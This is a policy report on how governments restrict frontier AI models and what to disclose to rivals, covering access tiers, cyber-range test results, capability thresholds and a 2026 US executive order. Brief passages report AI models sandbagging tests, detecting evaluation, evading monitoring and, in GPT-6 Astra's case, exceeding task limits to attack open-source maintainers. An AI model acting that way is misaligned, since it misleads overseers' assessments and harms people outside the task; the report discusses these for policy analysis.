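# Restricting Advanced AI Systems and Disclosing Them to Rival Governments

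## What limited-access AI systems are, and the decisions governments face

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer it to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them, a skill equally useful to people who repair software and people who break into it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside organisations that would use the model to secure their own systems, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The organisations used the model through ordinary cloud services, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits.

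Mythos Preview was a limited-access system, meaning a working AI system that is open only to selected users, its developer's staff or a state. Under general release, anyone can sign up to use a model or download it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, traces the practice of holding models back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic still made this choice itself. Its *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Mythos Preview, states that even the company's internal safety policy had not required the restriction. Within two months the US government was taking part in such choices. A government in that position has to decide who may use a system and what, if anything, to tell its rivals about it.

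### Weights, safeguards and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and people often use that number, called the training compute, as a rough proxy for the model's ability. Training produces a long list of numbers called the weights, and whoever has the weights can run the model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the leading downloadable models at around one terabyte, which fits on a hard drive from any electronics shop. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

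A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can monitor what customers do and cut them off. It can also choose to release the weights later. Once it makes the model open-weight, so that anyone can download the weights, nobody can withdraw access. Deleting a model does little to reassure a suspicious rival, because ordinary training scatters copies of the weights across many chips, and Barnett calls proving that every copy is gone an unsolved problem.

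Safeguards are measures that stop a model's users from getting dangerous help, such as refusals, filters and account checks. They matter for policy because a developer can make different products from the same weights. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and gives Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. The two are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains, but the public version has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. During the development of Mythos Preview, Anthropic also had a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. A government that restricts a model therefore has to specify which version it means, and if it allows the public version, it is relying on the safeguards to work.

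Officials and companies use capability evaluations to decide which AI systems need restricting. These evaluations test what a model can do in a given area, such as finding software flaws. A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which a restriction or review begins. The United States has a classified threshold for cyber abilities. Under Executive Order 14409, a model that passes this threshold is a covered frontier model, and its developer may volunteer it for government review before release. Tom's Hardware described this arrangement in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

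Even paid access worries developers because it allows distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This can pass on part of the original model's ability even if its developer never shares the weights. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to keep their strongest models unreleased partly for this reason, and to distil those models themselves into cheaper ones for sale.

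### Three kinds of limited-access system

Some systems go only to trusted partners, which are organisations allowed to use them before the public or instead of it. Mythos Preview is the obvious example, and access to it expanded quickly. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. In October it moved to three tiers of access, which security teams can apply for. RUSI's analysis distinguishes three kinds of partner: governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators who test its safety, and defenders who use it to repair their own software. It finds no shared standard for what access any of them should get.

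Other systems stay inside the company that built them. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a system available exclusively to its developer. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer a looser definition that covers any model doing privileged work inside the company, such as writing the code that trains its successor, even if outsiders can use it too. Companies often use a system internally first. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition. OpenAI planned to hold it back for months, even as it launched GPT-5. Some researchers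 expect more of this. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half thought companies would keep models capable of doing AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public deployment. These are the opinions of a small group, but companies have a clear incentive to do this, because a model that speeds up research is more useful to them if their competitors do not have it. This is a problem for governments, which cannot restrict or disclose a system they do not know about.

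The remaining kind is a system held by a state, about which little is public. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited a source who said the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, was among the Mythos users that Anthropic had not named. The Financial Times later reported, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt the model, which the agency was using for offensive operations. This is not a system that a state has built in secret, but it shows how a company's research offices, a bank's security team and an intelligence agency can all use the same model at once, under different rules and degrees of secrecy.

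### Three decisions that need not match

"Releasing" a model involves three decisions: whether a country's own citizens may use it, whether foreigners may use it, and whether to tell other governments about it. Public debate tends to treat these as one decision, but several times in 2026 they were made separately.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order's wording left Americans free to use both. But Anthropic said it could not reliably tell the two groups apart, according to TAG24's *US govt allows limited access to Anthropic's banned Mythos AI model*, and it shut the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms have Mythos 5 back. For practical reasons, an order about foreigners had led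 the government to decide on Americans' access as well. Every government knew throughout that both models existed.

Beijing could read the published test results for Mythos, like anyone else, but could not run the model. At a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access and the company refused, as the New York Times reported and Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* recounted.

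Friendly governments did not get equal access either. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview by mid-April. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed "trusted partner" access for allies. A diplomat quoted in Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models* said the partners might be countries or companies.

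A government can also restrict its own people's use of foreign models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) notes that the US Defense Department and other agencies ban Chinese models from government systems, while American firms, reportedly including Airbnb, build on Chinese open-weight models. The US government can forbid such use at home, but it can't control who else downloads the weights.

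### Five levels of disclosure

Telling another government about a system can mean anything from a sentence in a diplomatic note to a copy of the weights, so it helps to separate five levels of disclosure. Two papers on related problems are relevant to what a rival gains at each level. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, categorises the information that the British and American government testing institutes might share with a network of counterparts abroad. Charnock and colleagues do something similar for companies reporting to regulators and the public. Neither paper deals mainly with hostile recipients, so if anything, they understate the risks of disclosure to a rival.

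1. That the system exists. The rival learns that such a thing can be built, which may be reason enough to try, and gets some time to prepare its defences. Even this has commercial value: Charnock and colleagues count early knowledge of a new training run among the things that developers reasonably want to protect.

2. Its test results. The rival can now judge how far ahead or behind it is, and in what. Thurnherr warns that leaked results can point a competitor towards lines of research it would not have thought promising. Her scheme would by default keep the results of pre-release tests out of the network until the model is out, and after that leave the institutes to decide case by case. Detailed test methods carry a further risk, because a method for drawing out a dangerous ability during a test also works outside one.

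3. Its safeguards and users. This is where much of the reassurance lies, since the rival finds out who can use the system and what stops them from misusing it. It may also find out where to attack. Charnock and colleagues draw a useful line here: a general account of how a developer trains a model to behave well gives little away, but details of particular filters and monitors could show an adversary how to get round them.

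4. Use of the system. The rival gets the ability itself for as long as access lasts. It can check the earlier claims and put the model to work, and it can collect outputs for distillation. The provider can still log the queries and end the arrangement.

5. Its weights or methods. The rival has the model for good, can remove the safeguards, and can use the methods to build the next one. Barnett points out that even when a developer shares weights with a small group, it is extremely difficult to verify that nobody has copied them further.

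The steps are uneven because the first three levels give the other side only information about an ability, while the fourth and above give it the ability itself. The other side may not believe the information. Verification means checking that another party's declarations are true and its promises kept, and Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders without access to a company's models and the systems around them can hardly confirm a report beyond what the company chooses to reveal. A government that wants a rival to trust a test result may therefore have to let someone from outside run the test, which is close to letting them use the system.

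Incident notification is somewhat separate from this scale. It means warning another government that an AI system has failed or caused serious harm, or that someone has stolen it. A state could promise such warnings while disclosing nothing else about its AI systems.

### Why tell a rival, and why not

Those who favour disclosure worry that a state that cannot see what its rival has may prepare for the worst. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Open Skies Treaty, which let rival militaries fly unarmed surveillance over each other's territory, as a way of reducing that uncertainty. Such steps are called confidence-building measures. They are usually non-binding, often involve exchanging data, and are meant to make a rival's behaviour easier to predict. Barnett proposes one for AI, in which the United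 States and China would exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on the abilities of unreleased models, so that each could tell when the other was nearing something dangerous. A warning could also protect hospitals and banks on both sides, because rivals run much of the same software and Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Finally, disclosure can reassure rivals if they have some way to check it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this case for a joint American and allied AI project, which could show adversaries that it was hiding no computing clusters or training runs.

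One argument for secrecy is that telling a rival about an AI system may shorten the advantage it gives its owner, and a state cannot take the information back if relations sour. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI because of what such models can do. Bucknall and colleagues note that even cooperation on safety could harm the leading state, because the rival might gain more than the leader does or learn sensitive information about national security. Methods also need protecting, since a safeguard is easier to evade once an adversary has studied it. Disclosure may also provoke the race it was supposed to calm. Charnock and colleagues, who favour more openness overall, accept that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards its own internal research, competitors might feel compelled to speed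 up theirs. A government that heard the same news about a rival state could react in the same way.

### The kinds of evidence

Much of the disagreement is over facts about how rivals behave, and the evidence on that is scattered. Capability evaluations are the most direct measurements available. They can inform decisions about which systems to restrict and estimates of how long a lead might last, but they can't predict how a foreign government will react. The evidence on reactions comes from 2026, when the US, Chinese and several allied governments had to handle real restricted models. That record covers a few months and a handful of cases, and officials didn't disclose many of their reasons.

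Economists and political scientists have used formal models, small mathematical games in which states choose what to reveal, to study whether a rival speeds up more when it learns that a system exists than when it only suspects so. The conclusions follow strictly from the assumptions, so the assumptions need scrutiny. Experiments and simulation games put people in the role of the states, which adds human judgement but not the real stakes. Earlier dangerous technologies, above all nuclear weapons, provide cases with real rivals and real secrets, but warheads cannot be copied digitally as AI systems can. Detailed proposals for mutual disclosure show what an arrangement might contain, and diplomatic agreements, including the results of the dialogue between the United States and China, show how much of it governments have been willing to sign.

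## Testing what a system can do and how soon others will match it

Anyone deciding whether to restrict a model needs to estimate how much harm malicious users could do with it and how soon they will have another model that is just as capable. Tests can provide the first estimate, within limits. The second comes from comparing release dates and benchmark scores, and is much rougher.

### From a test score to a release decision

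Testers first have to define a specific threat, including the kind of damage and the skill level of the person causing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers founded, gives the example of a biological weapons attack. Testers could ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, with and without the model, and measure how much more often they succeed with it.

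Restricting a model can remove only the danger it adds to the tools people already have, so comparing it with those tools matters more than its raw score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 novices in 100 succeed at a task using only the internet, 18 succeed with a model anyone can already download, and 20 succeed with a new model. The new model adds 15 successes over the internet alone but only 2 over the downloadable model, so holding it back would prevent only 2.

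The developer also needs a threshold for intolerable risk. Some developers have published safety frameworks that list the abilities that would pose such a risk without sufficient safeguards. Listing them in advance guards against wishful thinking, since a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to find the test results acceptable.

The words "without sufficient safeguards" mean that a model that passes the threshold can still go on general release if its developer decides the safeguards will hold. That is harder to test than whether the model has a capability, which a single success can prove, because someone may still get round a filter after any number of failed attempts.

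In the best-known cyber tests of 2026, the model attacked a simulated network on its own and there was no comparison group, so the added danger has to be estimated by comparing one model with another. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence on Mythos Preview. Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's capabilities, and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a fair objection to keeping the restriction once GPT-5.5 was out, but a weaker one to imposing it on 7 April, when defenders could still gain a few weeks.

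### The British cyber-range results

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first round, in April. On short expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Because each puzzle tests a single skill and a real attack involves dozens of steps, AISI had also built The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

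The Last Ones was an easy target because nobody was defending the network, it had little defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

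A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's partners had also received it. The success rate on The Last Ones had doubled though the product name had not changed, so a government that had approved "Mythos Preview" in April would have been relying on an out-of-date test by May.

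AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none. AISI told the model to take administrative control of the research part of the network and gave it no other guidance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run.

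| Results published | Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time and cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none | – |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | not given |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | not given |
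| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer.

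Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's many caveats. The most important is that the network had automated protection on its machines but no security team and no other response to an intrusion. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, and the results are a fair guide to what a thief with the weights could do, but they are little help in judging what an ordinary customer could get from the public version. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons.

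The test also had a setup error. AISI, quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, explained that the models began with more access to internal systems than it had intended, though without login credentials. The runs therefore tested what a model can do once it is partly inside and left out much of the work of getting in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

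Other omissions may have made the models look weaker than they are. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could all have improved the results, and the institute didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. In April, it had found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its spending limit. A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* warns users of GPT-6.2 Astra about this. So although a good score is strong evidence of ability under the conditions of the test, a poor score is weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

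The jump from no successes to nothing but successes also makes progress look more abrupt than it was, because a range scored only on completion gives no credit for nearly finishing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 63%. The rate rose from 15% to 30% on the medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any at the top level. The improvement on the lower three levels is large, but it started well above zero and ended well short of 100%.

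Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded to the Zero Energy results in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. That seems about right, because the test supports a claim about less secure real networks but doesn't settle whether the models could break into well-guarded ones.

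### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and the terms of release

Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in two ways. The first is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws for which no fix exists yet) of every severity level in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy resembles the second much more than the first. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

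Before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. This standard requires less than proof, which is sensible because further testing takes time and a mistake could do serious harm. OpenAI then released the model as its first to reach that level. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that the model got a perfect score on a public benchmark of exploit writing and found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own.

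OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on general release in November, although it also rated that model Critical. Mowshowitz quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown telling people they could now use it for $20 a month. The public version has the cyber safeguards that AISI switched off for its tests, and OpenAI said before the first Astra launch that it had stepped up its testing of those safeguards and its own security.

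In April, Anthropic held back a model that could take over a weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts. By November, OpenAI was selling the public a model that had taken over a hardened network in every attempt. The companies decided differently mostly because OpenAI put more trust in its safeguards, and Anthropic has since made a similar choice by releasing Fable 5.2, a public version of Mythos 5.2 with safeguards. A government that copied a company's threshold into law would therefore also have to decide which safeguards are good enough and who checks them. Safeguards aimed at users also don't prevent every kind of harm. Gooding reports that in outside tests, GPT-6 Astra went beyond the limits of its tasks and attempted attacks on people who maintain open-source software.

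### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

A developer can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. By the time the developer has the results, its staff may have been using the model for weeks and a thief could already have copied it. A threshold based on training compute avoids this problem because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same figure.

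In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, posted on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that some of those had advanced the frontier. A Chinese account of the post, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, adds that many had used far fewer. A rule that started at 10²⁶ would not have covered most of Anthropic's models that year, because developers keep learning to get more ability out of each operation.

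Kaplan was replying to a proposal for a different kind of threshold. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers compare models by pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text once the first and largest stage of training is over, so a lower loss is better. Pachocki argued that pretraining loss has tracked progress since GPT-2, while other benchmarks become useless once models master them. Unlike a count of operations, it also reflects improvements in efficiency.

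Kaplan objected that a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, while a later model, o3, scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. A limit on pretraining loss would have covered GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also expected that developers would learn to game such a limit, and might rely even more on reinforcement learning to stay within it.

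Kaplan preferred to combine tests of the finished model, including its ability to evade monitoring, with outside auditors based inside the company and a delay before the company uses a new model to build the next one. This combination is harder to write into a rule than a single number. Kaplan also acknowledged that models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which weakens this approach.

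Compute is still useful for deciding which models to test, especially since outsiders might be able to check it. But Kaplan's figures imply that the threshold would have to be well below 10²⁶, where it would also cover many harmless models. Deciding whether to restrict a model requires measuring the dangerous ability itself, as the US government has done with its classified cyber benchmark.

### Taking the dangerous material out of training

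A developer can also try to make a model that never acquires a dangerous ability. This matters most for open-weight models, since their users can remove the safeguards. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

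The removal took away 9.5 percentage points, while general progress had added 57.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's explanation for results of this kind. AISI says that skill at cyberattacks increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. A model that can write and debug complicated software has most of the skills it needs to find bugs in other people's software. Moonshot's approach may work better against dangers that depend on specialised facts, but it seems to reduce cyber abilities only modestly. It still shows that a Chinese developer was willing to give up some performance to limit misuse, without an agreement that required it.

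### How long a restriction lasts

A restriction on one model works until somebody else releases a similar one. Researchers usually estimate how long that will take by counting the days between a closed model reaching a benchmark score and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December and found that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, also open-weight, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

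For cyber abilities in particular, Haigh cited AISI's estimate of four to six months, down from the six to ten months the institute found in 2025. Haigh concluded that open models with abilities like Astra's would probably arrive during 2027.

These figures agree more closely than one would expect, given how much the measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason is that developers of open models tune them, deliberately or not, to the public tests. The choice of period also affects the result. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compares the models of each era on the benchmarks that defined the state of the art at the time, because a test that separated models in 2023 is too easy to separate current ones.

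The lag can also change. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, puts the estimated lag for Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, at as much as nine months, up from between three and six. It attributes the increase to tighter US rules on renting chips abroad and to American companies making distillation harder. The average lag for past models may not hold for a sudden leap in capability. AISI warned that its measurement of the lag could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

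Which lag matters depends on the aim. If the aim is to keep an ability away from criminals, the open-weight lag is the right figure, because it measures how soon a capable model arrives that they can download or misuse. If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival state, the relevant lag is the time until that state can get a comparable model, which may be one that its companies have not released. If the aim is to stay ahead of other companies in the same country, the lag may be very short. GPT-5.5 had reached about the level of Mythos Preview in AISI's tests by mid-May, little more than a month after Anthropic announced its model.

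The starting date is uncertain as well. Comparisons like Raschka's begin when a closed model is released, but Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it. A four-month lag between public releases could therefore mean a longer or shorter lag between the systems each side actually has.

### Distillation and theft

A rival can match a model by doing its own research, but copying is faster. One way to copy is distillation, which means training a model on a large number of the original model's outputs, so the rival needs access to them. Tom's Hardware reports that it is widely believed Chinese companies made much of their recent progress this way, and that several of them deny it. The article also reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, that developers now hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek was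 reportedly struggling as a result.

The lag grew from three to six months to about nine after the crackdown, but the nine months is a journalist's estimate, and the new chip rules took effect in the same period, so nobody can yet separate the two causes. If the crackdown alone caused the increase, distillation had shortened the lag by three to six months for the companies that used it. Even without a reliable figure, it makes sense that limiting distillation would lengthen the lag. A model with a few hundred vetted users produces far fewer outputs for a rival to collect than one with millions of subscribers, so restricting access should lengthen the lag as well as keep the model away from attackers in the meantime.

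Theft of a model's weights is much worse for the owner because it cuts the lag to zero, so a government that counts on a lead of several months also depends on its companies' security. By Barnett's estimate, the weights fit on an ordinary hard drive. In the Zero Energy cyber range, a model took control of the research systems of a simulated company whose research was valuable and secret, which is close to what someone stealing weights would have to do. Zero Energy had no security team watching, as a real AI developer should, so the result does not show that such a theft would succeed. But it suggests that each new generation of models makes the weights of the next one harder to protect.

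### An illustrative example: patching before the rival catches up

The main public argument for restricting Mythos Preview was that the restriction would give defenders time. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported Anthropic's statement that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, some decades old. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates what that time is worth.

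Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Each month, defenders fix a share *p* of the flaws that remain. After *L* months a rival has an equally good model and finds whatever is left. The number of flaws still open on that day is

1,000 × (1 − *p*)^*L*

| Months until the rival matches the model (*L*) | Defenders fix 10% a month | Defenders fix 20% a month | Defenders fix 40% a month |
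|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 800 | 600 |
| 3 | 729 | 512 | 216 |
| 6 | 531 | 262 | 47 |
| 9 | 387 | 134 | 10 |
| 12 | 282 | 69 | 2 |

If a fifth of the remaining flaws are fixed each month, a three-month lead leaves 512 of 1,000 open and a nine-month lead leaves 134. Published estimates of the lead, *L*, cover about that range, so uncertainty about *L* alone changes the number left open almost fourfold. Doubling the patching rate helps more than doubling the lead. Raising the monthly share from 20% to 40% leaves 216 flaws after three months, while extending the lead from three months to six leaves 262. This holds for any starting share *p*, because (1 − *p*)² is always larger than 1 − 2*p*.

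Suppose the owner is considering telling the rival about the model. If it keeps quiet, the rival catches up in six months, when 262 flaws remain at the 20% rate. If it tells the rival, the rival becomes alarmed, puts more people on the problem and catches up in four months, when 410 flaws remain. Telling the rival is therefore a mistake if nothing else changes.

But the warning may also speed up the repairs. The rival's engineers can help to write fixes for the software that both sides use, and get them installed. If that raises the monthly share from 20% to 30%, only 240 flaws remain after four months and telling was slightly better than silence. In general, disclosure reduces the number of open flaws when

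(1 − *p*′)^*L*′ < (1 − *p*)^*L*

where *p*′ and *L*′ are the patching share and the lag after the rival has been told. Here the two choices break even when *p*′ is about 28%. If the rival was already working as fast as it could, so that the lag stays at six months, any increase in patching is a pure gain: at 25% a month, 178 flaws remain instead of 262.

The answer also depends on whether one counts the flaws open on the day the rival catches up or the total over the months that follow. Suppose the rival catches up in four months and patching rises only to 25%. On the day the rival catches up, 316 flaws are open, compared with 262 under secrecy. But defenders keep patching after that day, and they do it faster than they would under secrecy. Adding up the flaws open in each month from then on gives 1,000 × (1 − *p*)^*L* ÷ *p*, or about 1,311 "flaw-months" under secrecy and 1,266 with disclosure.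 A government worried about one massive attack as soon as the rival is ready would prefer secrecy, while one worried about a steady run of attacks would narrowly prefer disclosure.

All of this assumes that the owner discloses the model's existence and abilities but not the list of unfixed flaws, which the rival could use the same day. Even a published fix can help an attacker, who can study it to work out what was broken. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits after the fixes were public but before users had received them. For those flaws, the rival didn't need a model as capable as the restricted one. A flaw should therefore count as fixed only once people have installed the update, which is one reason the NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities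 within hours.

Some systems never get the update. Old equipment, for example, may have no manufacturer left to write one. Haigh advises taking systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. If 100 of the 1,000 flaws cannot be patched and defenders fix 20% of the remaining patchable flaws each month, 336 flaws remain after six months and 162 after a year. A longer lead would not bring the number below 100 unless the unpatchable systems were taken offline.

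## How the United States restricted models in 2026

The US government objected to who could use restricted models before it had a procedure for deciding this. In the spring of 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to open Mythos Preview to about 120 companies instead of 50, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials cited security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve government customers. Anthropic denied any shortage. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft of an executive order would have made government review of new models mandatory. A draft that President Trump abandoned in May included a request for 90 days of access. The order he signed on 2 June made review voluntary and cut the period to 30 days.

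### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and section 3 contains the rules on frontier models.

Under section 3(a), the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how its own model scored. The designation depends only on cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

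The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to designating each model, and Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* takes it to include individual models. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final word to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA presumably understands cyberattacks better than a civilian regulator would, but it was also reportedly using Mythos for offensive operations, so it would be judging models it may want for itself.

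The NSA can designate a model without the developer's consent, and the developer can choose only whether to grant access afterwards. However, the NSA would normally need the developer's help to test an unreleased model, so an unwanted designation is more likely once a model is on sale. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, who objected that the NSA applies a benchmark that outsiders can't see or contest.

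Section 3(b) describes the voluntary part. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, then give it access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though news reports often described it as 30 days before release. The developer can also "collaborate" with the government to choose those partners. The order does not specify who prevails if they disagree, or what happens if officials find something alarming near the end of the period.

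Other parts of the order are meant to widen access. Section 2 directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists several weaknesses in the review. Developers might decline to take part, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The government would also store sensitive details about many companies' models in its own systems, which could attract attackers.

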